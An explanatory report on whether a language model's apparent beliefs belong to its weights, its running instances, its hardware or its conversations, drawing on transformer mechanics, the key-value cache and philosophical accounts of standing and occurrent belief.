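# Whether a language model's beliefs belong to its weights or to its conversations

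## How a language model stores and uses information

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and a single model takes part in many separate conversations at once. Suppose two people are talking to the same model. One mentions that her office has moved to Lyon, and the other mentions that his is still in Leeds. Both ask which public holidays fall in May. Her list includes 8 May, which is a holiday in France but normally a working day in England, and his list has the English bank holidays. Later he asks what to pack for a visit to a client in Lyon, and the answer includes a passport and a French plug adaptor.

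The answers in both conversations fit the belief that Lyon is in France, but only the answers in hers fit the belief that the user's office is in Lyon. The first apparent belief seems common to both conversations, while the one about the office move seems to exist only in hers. Saying that "the chatbot" has these beliefs is too vague, because "the chatbot" could mean the model both people are using, the exchange one of them is having, the chips that do the arithmetic, or the helpful character whose lines appear on the screen. Philosophers make a possibly related distinction between standing beliefs, which people have even when they are not using them, and occurrent states, which are active at a particular time.

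One can ask whether a language model's beliefs belong to its weights or to its conversations without settling whether it has real beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes chatbots as having "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief that Lyon is in France if one can interpret its behaviour, by some suitable scheme, as that of something that believes Lyon is in France. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) note in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a long report on AI consciousness, that this definition leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. They also note that behaviour alone cannot separate a system that believes from one that only behaves as if it did, and that developers train language models to reproduce human conversation, so one would expect belief-like behaviour either way.

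That limit matters little for the question of what has the beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, observe that even someone who treats mental states in language models as a useful fiction must say which entity the fiction is about. A sensible answer requires some knowledge of where the information about Lyon and Leeds is located and how it gets into the replies.

### Training and weights

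Language models are neural networks. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a neural network as layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has about 70 billion weights. How the units connect is called the architecture. The architecture and weights together define a function from input text to output, and that function is the model.

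Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. During training, an algorithm runs the network on enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The network learns to estimate P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}), the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives a high probability to "be". Developers then train the network further on example conversations and on human rankings of its replies, which turns a program that continues any text into one that answers questions.

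The training text contains many sentences in which Lyon appears among French things, and weights that predict those sentences well will also lead the model to give French holidays when the topic is an office in Lyon. Nobody enters "Lyon is in France" into a table during training. The weights stay fixed after training, so neither her message nor his changes them.

### One pass through the layers

When she sends her question about holidays, the software assembles the context: any instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, the conversation so far (including her remark about the move) and the new question. Each token in the context then goes through the network. Beckmann and Butlin describe how this works in the transformer, the architecture that most language models use.

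The network first turns the token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, 80 of them in Llama 3 70B. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, which works on one position at a time. Both kinds of layer add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last block, one more matrix converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

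Activations are the temporary numbers that the network computes while producing its output. They are easy to confuse with weights because both are numbers inside the same system. The network uses the same weights for every user, multiplying by them to compute activations that depend on the text.

Researchers can partly interpret activations. They have found that particular directions in the residual stream correspond to particular concepts or properties, which they call features. How far the activation vector extends along a direction reflects how strongly that feature is present. Beckmann and Butlin give a simplified example with the words "Michael Jordan plays". An attention layer carries a *Michael* feature to the position of "Jordan". Perceptron layers there combine the two names into a *Michael Jordan* feature and retrieve an associated feature, *plays basketball*, from the weights.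 Another attention layer carries this feature to the position of "plays", and the network predicts "basketball".

Something similar presumably happens with Lyon. The text in her conversation supplies the city's name, and the weights supply its country. His conversation's activations may contain nothing about Lyon until he brings up his client, although the same weights would have given the same answer if he had asked an hour earlier.

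### Attention and the key-value cache

The location of her office, however, was not in any training text. It appears only in the context, several sentences before the question that depends on it, and attention connects the two.

Each attention layer has several parts called heads, which work in parallel. For every token, each head uses its weights to compute a key, a value and a query, which are three further vectors. The key works as an index entry for whatever information is present at that position, and the value contains the information itself. The query determines what the current position draws on. The head compares the query with the key at every position up to and including the current one, converts the comparisons into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. For a query q, keys k_s and values v_s, the standard formula is

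output = Σ_s a_s v_s, where a_s = exp(q·k_s / √d) / Σ_r exp(q·k_r / √d)

and d is the length of a key. The head adds its output, after one more multiplication by weights, to the residual stream at the current position. So while the network is working on the holiday list, queries at the end of the text can match keys from the words "office" and "Lyon" near the beginning, and the matching values bring that information forward. In his conversation the same weights produce the queries, but the keys and values come from a sentence about Leeds.

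Attention in these models runs only from later tokens to earlier ones, so the keys and values for "Lyon" stay the same however long the conversation becomes. The software can store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. As *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) explains, a model first processes the whole input ("prefill") and then generates its output one token at a time ("decode"). Prefill is comparatively quick because all the input tokens already exist and the chips can process them in parallel.

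The cache is large. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. Each token adds roughly 164,000 numbers to the cache, counting a key and a value for every head and layer. A thousand-token conversation would therefore produce about 164 million temporary numbers, compared with the model's 70 billion permanent ones.

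A transformer's residual stream starts afresh with every token, but its cache feeds results from earlier passes straight into later ones. Chandaria and colleagues leave out the cache when they write that a transformer "resets completely between forward passes", so that only the output text remains. The cache can, however, be recomputed from the weights and the text. Beckmann and Butlin report that when a conversation moves to a new server, the new server usually does this by running a prefill on the transcript, which produces the same cache apart from small rounding differences.

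| | During a conversation | In the two example conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay fixed | Identical |
| Context | Grows with each message and reply | Different after any shared opening instructions |
| Activations | New for every token | Different once the texts differ |
| Key-value cache | Grows with every token; the software can delete and rebuild it | Different once the texts differ |

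A company can train its model further on what users write. This produces new weights, and so strictly speaking a new model, which later conversations can run on.

### What might have the beliefs

Most of the candidates correspond to some part of this machinery or some way of grouping its activity.

- The model is the function that the architecture and weights define. Her conversation and his run on one and the same model.
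- A running copy on hardware, or physical instance, is a particular set of chips running the model over some period of time.
- An instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever chips do the computing, so the example contains two. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, define it by its text, as the base model plus a particular opening stretch of context. Chalmers, like Beckmann and Butlin, says "virtual instance".
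- A thread is a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the last. It matters when a company switches models partway through, say from a quick model to one that reasons at length. Her conversation would then involve two instances and one thread.
- A persona is a stable, recognisable profile of apparent beliefs, values and traits that a model can adopt in many conversations. The helpful assistant is the persona that most users meet, and presumably both people in the example are dealing with it.

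Other authors draw the distinctions differently. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, propose four levels at which one can count language models, partly by analogy with software. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI character, cites a list of six possible AI selves, including a model's lineage and the larger system of tools and software around it. Chalmers settles on virtual entities tied to conversation threads, for reasons that depend on how one ascribes beliefs. Different bearers could also hold different beliefs, so the model might have the belief about Lyon's country while an instance has the one about the office.

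### Why hardware is a poor candidate

The chips do not correspond one-to-one with conversations, since a chip can process many conversations and a conversation can run on many chips. This is a problem for choosing the chips, even though they may seem the obvious choice as the only physical objects on the list.

One conversation uses many chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running DeepSeek, a Chinese model, on 12 machines with 8 graphics processors each, with prefill and decode on different processors. Even one token can cross several chips. DeepSeek's layers contain many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for every token at every layer. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that these experts sit on different processors.

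The next message may go to a different machine, because chatbot companies keep many identical servers and send each request to whichever is convenient, according to the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The machines may also use different kinds of chip. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a statement from Anthropic that Claude runs on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. The statement followed a series of faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse. One was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour, according to the software news site InfoQ (2025). So the choice of machine can affect what users read. But if the beliefs belonged to the machines, a belief about her office would have to change owners whenever her conversation moved to another machine.

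How often conversations move between servers is less clear. Glenn Lockwood, who collects what Anthropic has disclosed about its systems, notes that the company ties sessions to particular servers to reuse the key-value cache. Where companies do this, a conversation may stay on the same servers for some time, and the argument from movement is much weaker.

Chip sharing is a harder problem for the view that beliefs belong to the chip. A processor works on many users' requests almost simultaneously, so it could handle both example conversations in the same second. It would then have to believe both that "this user's office" is in Lyon and that "this user's office" is in Leeds. The two claims don't contradict each other, since they are about different offices, but the computation never combines them, because queries from her conversation are never compared with keys from his. Matching each belief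 to its user requires looking at the separate conversations, which means attributing the beliefs to instances rather than to the chip.

Neither problem arises when someone runs a small model on a home computer and has one conversation with it, because the hardware and the instance coincide for as long as the conversation lasts. But if she copied the transcript to a second computer with the same model, a prefill would rebuild the cache, and 8 May would still be on her list of holidays.

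## Standing and occurrent belief, and the proposal to divide them

People use very few of their beliefs at any given moment. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is in France. Philosophers call this a standing, or dispositional, belief. If someone asks her where Paris is when she is awake and the answer comes to mind, she is in an occurrent state, which may end a moment later when she thinks about something else.

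The same distinction applies to things without minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) compares "salt dissolves in water" with "some salt is dissolving in water". The first is true of salt in a sealed jar because the salt would dissolve if someone put it in water, even though none of it is dissolving now.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network's activations encode occurrent attitudes and its weights encode dispositional ones. The suggestion takes up only two short sentences in brackets, in a paper mostly about something else, but it is a natural starting point for the idea that standing beliefs belong to the trained model and occurrent ones to the conversation. Whether this division works depends partly on what a standing belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

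### Beliefs as stored representations

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some version of the view that believing something involves having a representation of it in one's head. In the encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then remembers it while watching a video about molluscs. On this account, Kai stored a representation of the fact on first reading it. Kai had a standing belief for as long as the representation stayed in memory, and an occurrent belief while using it.

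A person can remember a horoscope without believing it. To count as a belief, a stored representation must also be ready for use in reasoning and in working out how to get what one wants. Philosophers sometimes say, metaphorically, that such a representation is in the "belief box".

One difficulty is that people seem to believe more than they could store. Anyone who knows that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. The usual reply is that people store the explicit belief that there are eight and hold the others implicitly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that someone believes a thing implicitly if she could derive it quickly from an explicit belief. But quickness is a matter of degree, so this test gives no sharp boundary between what someone already believes and what she would only work out if asked.

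Dennett's example of a chess program is harder for representationalists to handle. The program's strategies lead it to bring its queen out early in almost every game, but no line of its code contains that instruction, and nobody could quickly derive it from any line. Few philosophers would credit a chess program with beliefs, but a person's mind could work in the same way. If representationalists count a belief-like pattern of behaviour as belief without a matching representation, their view becomes hard to distinguish from its main rival.

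### Beliefs as patterns of disposition

On the rival view, dispositionalism, someone has a belief because of the pattern in their actual and potential behaviour. Suppose an alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. For a dispositionalist, any representations in his head matter only because they produce the pattern of behaviour. Interpretivism, a similar view, ascribes beliefs to anything whose behaviour they help to predict.

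In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) proposes that each belief has a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with it, and that to believe something is to match its stereotype well enough. For example, if Joe believes that there is beer in the fridge, he will tend to say so in the right circumstances, go to the fridge when he wants a beer, feel surprised if he finds none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. These dispositions involve behaviour, conscious experience and further thinking. The list could be extended indefinitely, and no single item on it is necessary or sufficient for the belief.

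Joe might fail to do some of these things and still have the belief. He may be stingy and keep quiet about the beer when a thirsty guest arrives. Schwitzgebel excuses this silence because Joe would conform to the stereotype again once the guest had gone. The case is less clear if Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is beer. He then has only some of the dispositions. Schwitzgebel thinks that in such cases it may be wrong to say either that Joe believes there is beer in the fridge or that he doesn't. This is harder to accommodate if a representation must be either in Joe's head or not.

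In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) describe Schwitzgebel's account as a small adjustment to older dispositionalism and dispute its supposed advantage over representationalism. A long-standing worry about dispositional accounts is that people's behaviour does not always reflect their beliefs. For example, someone in Moscow in 1937 might have thought Stalin's purges were wrong but prudently kept quiet. Schwitzgebel can reply that this person still has the relevant private thoughts and feelings.

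That reply may not work for a language model. If the model has no conscious experiences, it can match only the parts of a stereotype that concern behaviour and reasoning, so on the 2002 account it would at most partly have beliefs. Schwitzgebel has since proposed a modified notion, "belief*", which Chalmers describes as a way to avoid questions about consciousness.

The choice between the two accounts also affects whether it makes sense to ask where a neural network stores a belief. It does if beliefs are stored representations. If they are patterns of disposition, the question is a bit like asking where someone's bad temper is located. One can still ask which parts of the network explain the pattern, which is what many researchers want to know anyway.

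### A sum nobody has done

Most adults have never considered what 245 + 382 is. If you ask one of them, she will probably say 627 after a few seconds. It would be odd to say that she had believed this since primary school, even though she would have given the same answer all along.

In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A dispositional belief is one that a person has already formed and kept, and can bring to mind. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief she does not yet have. Most adults have a dispositional belief that Paris is in France, but are only disposed to believe that 245 + 382 = 627. The two can look alike from the outside because both lead to the right answer, but a person recalls the first answer and has to work out the second.

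A language model that answers "627" might have memorised the sum from its training text or might work it out. Tsvetkov's *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?* describes experiments by Nikankin and colleagues which suggest that models do arithmetic by combining many rough rules. One neuron, for example, was strongly active for subtractions whose results typically fall between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of numbers in that range. If a model does our addition in a similar way, nothing in its weights corresponds to that sum in particular. The weights would make the model answer "627", but by Audi's standard this would not be enough for a dispositional belief.

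The holidays in Lyon may be a similar case. The training text presumably contains many statements that Lyon is in France and many that 8 May is a holiday in France, but it may contain very few that 8 May is a holiday in Lyon. So the model's correct list doesn't show that it had a standing belief about Lyon's holidays before the user asked.

### Whether any belief is strictly occurrent

In *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought*, Crane argues that there are no occurrent beliefs. To believe something is to take it to be the case, and to go on doing so when one's attention moves elsewhere. Beliefs must last in this way to guide action. A creature that took things to be the case only while perceiving them would have to keep relearning every fact about its surroundings. A conscious judgement ends when the person falls asleep or starts thinking about something else, so it does not last as a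 belief must. Crane thinks that what people call an occurrent belief is an episode of being conscious of a belief.

Crane thinks it would be misleading to say that "belief" has two senses, standing and occurrent, because an occurrent belief ceases to exist when we fall asleep and a standing belief does not. He also points out that nobody talks about occurrent knowledge, although knowledge guides behaviour much as belief does.

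Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, reaches a similar conclusion for a more practical reason. He first notes that in English we can say that Corina is running, but not that Armando "is believing" that New York may not exist in 200 years. He gives this little weight, and mainly argues that a person can make a judgement without having the corresponding belief. We don't call a breakage "occurrent fragility", because things that are not fragile sometimes break. He thinks we shouldn't call a judgement an occurrent belief for the same reason.

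One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Ben, who reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. Ben immediately realises that he needs a different route, but the next two mornings he drives towards the bridge anyway. A more serious example is Juliet, a professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely judges, whenever she considers the matter, that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised when a black student makes a clever comment than when a white student does, and this bias affects her grading. Schwitzgebel thinks that Juliet clearly judges the races to be equally intelligent but is somewhere between believing it and not believing it.

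A chatbot could behave like Ben. It might answer the news of the office move with congratulations and advice about Lyon, then list the English bank holidays when asked about May. Its first reply would fit the judgement that the office is now in Lyon, but its behaviour over the whole conversation would not fit the belief. Chalmers makes the related suggestion that models whose answers depend on how a question is phrased make different judgements about the issue at different times.

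Pitt, in *Conscious Belief*, disagrees with Crane and denies that the sleeper literally believes anything. On his view, saying that she believes Paris is in France is like saying that she sings well, which describes what happens when she sings. It means roughly that she affirms the proposition when she consciously considers it, and for Pitt this conscious affirmation is the belief. *The Ins and Outs of Conscious Belief* disagrees with both. It rejects Crane's arguments that beliefs are never conscious, and argues along Freudian lines that some beliefs are active without being conscious.

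If Crane is right, a language model's activations could at most encode judgements, and any beliefs would be standing ones. If Pitt is right, a model has no beliefs when nobody is running it, and it may have none even when it is running, since it may not be conscious. The view that beliefs can be active but unconscious is the most convenient of the three positions, because it lets us call a state active without first settling whether the model is conscious. Chalmers writes only that occurrent attitudes are "active at a given time", and he already prefers the word "judgment" to "occurrent belief", so Crane's objection does little to weaken the proposal about weights and activations.

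### Chalmers's proposal

The proposal comes from a discussion of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain AI systems' behavior by their internal mechanisms. Chalmers wants researchers to look not only for features for individual concepts but also for propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and researchers would want to know which. They would also want to know whether the system has a given proposition as a goal or as part of its picture of the world.

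He allows for "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. So the proposal doesn't depend on whether language models have real beliefs.

Chalmers introduces the division between weights and activations with the words "roughly speaking", and he gives no argument for it. Tsvetkov suggests a motivation: activations reflect what a network's units are doing at the moment, while weights reflect what the network learned in training and can readily retrieve. One can spell out the reasoning like this:

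1. A dispositional attitude lasts while it is inactive and can become active. An occurrent attitude is active at a particular time.
2. A network's weights last whether or not it is running, and together with an input they determine its activations.
3. A network's activations exist only while it is processing an input.
4. A network has nowhere to encode attitudes except its weights and its activations.
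5. So the weights encode dispositional attitudes, and the activations encode occurrent ones.

Experiments give some support to both halves of the conclusion. For the weights, Chalmers discusses work by Meng and colleagues (2022) on the model GPT-J. They gave it the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and disrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer continued with "Paris". They then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Apart from the last layer before the output, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. When researchers adjusted the weights in that area so that the model answered "Rome", it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

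This is roughly what one would expect if the researchers had changed a standing belief. But the change was patchy. The edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", although a person who believed the tower was in Rome could easily have done so.

For the activations, he cites a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained on the board game Othello. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the position of the pieces from the network's activations. They also altered the activations so that a square with a black piece appeared to have a white one, and the network then made moves that suited the altered board.

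Tsvetkov objects that such results don't show that the network encodes whole propositions. It might encode a square and a colour separately, with the probe combining them. This is a reasonable objection to calling the states beliefs, but it matters less for the question of where the information is, because the information about the board affected the moves either way.

The proposal concerns where a network encodes attitudes, so it leaves open whether the weights have any beliefs or merely underlie the beliefs of something else. Tsvetkov also says that one can interpret networks in terms of propositional attitudes without accepting such a strict division.

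### Beliefs that follow from other beliefs

Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. He thinks dispositional beliefs would be difficult to log, because a system that believes a proposition p arguably also believes "p or q" for every other proposition q, which would make a complete log infinitely long. In one of Tsvetkov's examples, the chess program would also believe that either moving the queen to f8 will win or the moon is made of cheese.

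One remedy is to log only the occurrent attitudes. Tsvetkov replies that this would leave out much of what explains a system's behaviour. If a model's weights encode a harmful stereotype, they may make certain words more likely in its replies even when the model is not actively "thinking" about the stereotype. A log of the model's judgements might look faultless, as a log of Juliet's would.

Some readers of Chalmers's paper objected that the problem starts earlier, with a definition of dispositional belief that treats believing p and believing things that imply p as the same kind of state. Suppose two networks both answer yes when asked whether Lyon is in France or Spain. One retrieves "Lyon is in France" and then applies a general procedure for questions containing "or", while the other has memorised the answer to this particular question. Under the definition, both have the same dispositional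 belief. But if an engineer edited the stored fact so that Lyon was in Belgium, the first network would start answering no and the second might still answer yes. Predicting their answers after the edit would therefore require knowing about this difference.

The definition could limit how much computation may lie between the weights and the answer. This would be Dennett's test with computing steps in place of seconds, and someone would still have to choose the limit. Tsvetkov considers whether networks might reduce the problem by themselves, because they rely on shortcuts and ignore many consequences of what they have learned. A network studied by Vafa and colleagues (2024) learned to give usable directions around Manhattan, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from those directions contained impossible streets. The network might well not accept what its own directions imply. It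 is unknown how many implied beliefs such shortcuts would remove.

This poses little problem for a dispositionalist. Schwitzgebel, for example, counts a readiness to draw obvious conclusions as part of believing that there is beer in the fridge. It is more of a problem for Chalmers, because he says that the weights encode dispositional attitudes. If the weights encode everything that they would lead the model to say given a suitable input, then they encode the belief that the user's office is in Lyon, since they lead the model to say so once her message is in the context. By the same reasoning, they also encode the belief that it is in Leeds. "Encode" must therefore mean something stricter, and in a stricter sense the weights contain nothing about her office.

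### Where content comes from and whether it is in use

The office move is a problem for the proposal because the proposal treats two distinctions as one. The first is whether content came from training or from the conversation. The second is whether the content is in use or at rest. Content from either source can be in either condition, so there are four cases. The grid below is this report's own analysis, not Chalmers's or Tsvetkov's.

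Here, content is in use when it noticeably affects the text the model is producing, and at rest when it is available but has no noticeable effect. For example, if a user mentions an office move at turn 1, asks about the May holidays at turn 2, and wants help wording a birthday card at turn 20, the office move is probably at rest by then.

| | At rest | In use |
|---|---|---|
| **From training** | "Lyon is in France", while the model is writing the birthday message. The weights encode it. | "Lyon is in France", while the model is listing the May holidays. Activations encode it, and the weights supplied it. |
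| **From the conversation** | "The user's office is in Lyon", while the model is writing the birthday message. The context contains it, and so does the key-value cache. | "The user's office is in Lyon", while the model is listing the May holidays. Activations encode it, and attention supplied it from earlier in the text. |

Chalmers's proposal gives the right result in three of the four cases: "Lyon is in France" at rest, and both pieces of content in use. It does so because it doesn't require occurrent attitudes to come from the conversation. A cruder version, which assigns general knowledge to the model and everything active to the conversation, does worse. It would assign "Lyon is in France" to both when the model writes the holiday list, because that content is general knowledge and is also active.

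The proposal gets one case wrong, the office move at turn 20. The belief about the move is inactive, so the proposal places it in the weights. But the weights are the same in the other user's conversation, where the office is in Leeds.

The belief about the office move passes the usual tests for a standing belief rather well, though one could deny that it is one. If she asks at turn 21 about public holidays in July, the model can give her 14 July, so the information has survived a change of subject, as Crane requires. It is also more than what Audi calls a disposition to believe, because the model received it at turn 1 and doesn't need to work it out. For the rest of the conversation, the model also has many of the dispositions a dispositionalist would look for, such as a tendency to question a plan for her to drop into the Leeds office at lunchtime. If anything, the storage account fits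 the office move better than it fits "Lyon is in France", because the words about the move have their own entries in the cache.

The cache consists of activations, so a defender of the proposal can rightly say that everything from the conversation is in the activations. But the defender must then give up the claim that activations encode only what is active. The third premise of the argument above is false of language models with a cache, because some activations outlast the computation that produced them. The fourth premise also leaves out the context, from which the software can rebuild the cache. It is harder to say whether a transcript that nobody is processing could itself hold a belief. Philosophers ask a similar question about a forgetful man and his notebook.

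People can have standing beliefs that don't last long. A hotel guest believes for three nights that her room is on the fourth floor, including while she is asleep, and may have forgotten by the following week. So the belief about the office may still be a standing belief, even though it disappears with the conversation while "Lyon is in France" lasts as long as the model does.

A more technical objection is that the office move is never entirely at rest. The attention formula gives every earlier position a share greater than zero, so the word "Lyon" contributes a little to every later token, including those in the birthday message. Being in use is therefore a matter of degree, and the grid needs a practical test. Researchers can change "Lyon" to "Leeds" in turn 1, run the conversation again, and see whether the probabilities of the words in the birthday message change much. If they don't,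 the information counts as at rest for the purposes of the grid. For content from training, researchers could make the corresponding change to the weights, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment, although such edits are less precise than changing one word in a transcript.

The distinction between training and conversation is not always clear either. The model's answer that 8 May is a holiday at her office draws on both. Once written, the answer is part of the context, so at turn 30 the model can look up the date there without inferring it again from the office being in France.

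## Whether a file of weights can have beliefs or active states

When nobody is using a language model, its weights may be no more than a large file on a disk. At two bytes per number, the 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes. The file will be the same next year as it is today unless someone edits or deletes it, so it is hard to see how it could be making a judgement about Lyon this afternoon. One can put the difficulty as a short argument:

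1. An occurrent state is something that happens at a particular time.
2. Nothing happens in a stored file of weights.
3. So a stored file of weights has no occurrent states.

The first premise suits the standard examples, such as a judgement that someone makes at noon. But something can happen without changing, as when a steady hum goes on for an hour. A thing can also be active while the parts that shape its activity stay the same. A piano has the same strings all evening, but it may be sounding a C at nine o'clock. So a language model's fixed weights don't rule out active states. They show only that the weights are not themselves the judgements, because judgements come and go during a conversation while the weights stay fixed.

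According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers gives three reasons for denying that the model is what users talk to: it doesn't change, it is an abstract thing that need not exist anywhere in the world, and its behaviour differs too much between conversations. The first is probably the weakest, because a machine that runs an unchanging function still goes through different states with every token.

The second premise is false if taken literally. Electrical charges in the disk drift slightly, and a backup program may read every number in the file overnight. But the program would do the same with 140 gigabytes of photographs. The premise should say that nothing happens in the file that makes use of what the numbers encode, and that seems true. Congdon (2025) writes in the blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that weights are numbers, and that they compute nothing until hardware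 uses them.

The argument therefore holds for the file, but it doesn't yet follow that "the model" has no active states, because people use that phrase for more than one thing.

### Three things called "the model"

In the strict sense, the model is a mathematical function, which *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) calls a "bare-bones" language model. Functions don't occur at particular times, although people can compute them at particular times, as when someone squares a number. If functions exist at all, the one that Llama 3 70B computes existed before Meta trained the model. That function cannot be making a judgement at 3 p.m., because nothing about it happens at one time rather than another.

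The file is a physical record of the numbers that specify this function. It has a location and a creation date, and a company can keep several copies.

People also use "the model" to mean the copies of the weights in the memory of many machines, together with the chips and software that apply them to users' messages. This deployed model is active while it processes messages, so the argument about the file doesn't apply to it. It is unclear whether any of this activity belongs to the deployed model as a whole or all of it belongs to particular conversations.

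Every activation comes from applying the weights to a particular text, even when one chip processes several conversations at once. If hundreds of users are asking about France at 3 p.m., hundreds of separate computations contain something about France. One could say that the model is thinking about France, but only in the way one says that Britain is watching the football, when all the watching is done by individual people.

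Groups sometimes have active states that none of their members has. An orchestra can be playing a C major chord while each violinist plays a single note, because the notes combine in the hall. The software that serves a language model doesn't combine the activations of different users' conversations in any such way.

The deployed model's active states seem to be only those of its conversations. One objection is that a person has a toothache because of what is happening in one tooth, so a model could be making a judgement because of what is happening in one conversation. But a toothache affects the rest of the person, who can't concentrate and rings the dentist. The judgement that one user's office has moved to Lyon affects nothing in another user's conversation. The answer might be different for a system whose conversations shared activations as they ran.

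### A sleeper, a patient and an encyclopaedia

A sleeping person makes no judgements about Lyon either, but most philosophers would say she still believes it is in France. So the file might have standing beliefs even though it has no active states.

Shanahan thinks it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare model but misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. He argues that the word "belief" originally applies to people and animals, and helps us make sense of their behaviour. He means this as advice about using the word, and he rejects the idea that there is a deeper fact about what a language model "really" is.

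Knowledge encoded in a thing need not be knowledge that the thing has. A library, for example, contains a lot of knowledge but has no beliefs. A file of weights can likewise encode knowledge without having beliefs, even if, as philosophers usually hold, whoever knows something also believes it.

Shanahan finds the word "belief" more appropriate as engineers build more around the model. A simple chatbot adds a loop that picks tokens and another that takes turns with the user. It is natural to say loosely that such a chatbot "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of", but he would hesitate to use "belief" in its full sense because the chatbot can't look to see whether a pot is full of water. Cameras, web searches and robot bodies each make the word fit better. Many chatbots can now look at pictures, search the web and run code, so the word fits them somewhat better than it fits a simple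 chatbot. It still fits the bare model least, however capable the systems built on it.

Some dispositionalists have their own reason to deny that a file of weights has beliefs. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version of dispositionalism, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), someone believes a thing, roughly, if she tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants if that thing and her other beliefs were true. A file doesn't act or want anything. *AI Wellbeing* argues that "language agents" can have beliefs on almost every theory it considers, but these agents are active systems, not files.

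Passivity alone can't be the reason to deny that the file has beliefs, because people are sometimes passive too. A ringing phone can wake someone who is asleep, but a patient under general anaesthetic can't answer questions until the drug wears off, and hardly anyone would say that she loses her beliefs in the meantime. Containing information isn't enough for belief either, since an encyclopaedia contains a plainer statement that Lyon is in France than any set of weights does, yet has no beliefs.

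The patient seems to differ from the encyclopaedia in that she will use the information herself once she wakes, for her own purposes and along with her other beliefs. The encyclopaedia's information has an effect only when a reader, who already has beliefs and purposes, looks something up.

Like the encyclopaedia, the file will never start doing anything by itself. But it is more like the patient in two ways. First, its contents can have an effect without anyone understanding them. The engineer who loads the weights may never have heard of Lyon, and the chips only do arithmetic. Second, the weights supply the means of using the information, since they connect Lyon to the French holidays, a step that an encyclopaedia leaves to the reader.

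An important difference is that the sleeping patient will wake up and answer questions, while the file itself never will. To run a model, software copies the weights from the disk into the chips' memory. If someone then deleted the file, the conversations would carry on. A better counterpart to the sleeper is an idle server that already has the weights in memory and needs only a message to start answering.

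### The glass and its molecular bonds

A wine glass is fragile because of how its molecules are bonded. Philosophers call this bonding the fragility's categorical base and the glass its bearer. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, argue that every disposition has a causal base, that the base and the disposition are distinct, and that the disposition itself causes nothing. One reason to think they are distinct is that a china cup is also fragile but has a different structure from a wine glass. The usual reason for the last claim is that the bonding and the blow are enough to explain why the glass broke, so fragility isn't needed as a further cause.

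Each of these claims has critics. Bauer, for instance, names several philosophers who think dispositions could exist without a separate base. This matters little for language models, because engineers can inspect every weight.

The distinction between bearer and base suggests that running instances, rather than the weights, may be the bearers of standing beliefs, with the weights as the base. On this view, two users' instances each believe that Lyon is in France, just as two glasses from one factory are each fragile. The instances agree because they run on the same weights. If an engineer edited the weights, all later conversations would change, but this wouldn't show that the weights have the belief, just as a bad batch of glasses wouldn't show that the factory's recipe is fragile.

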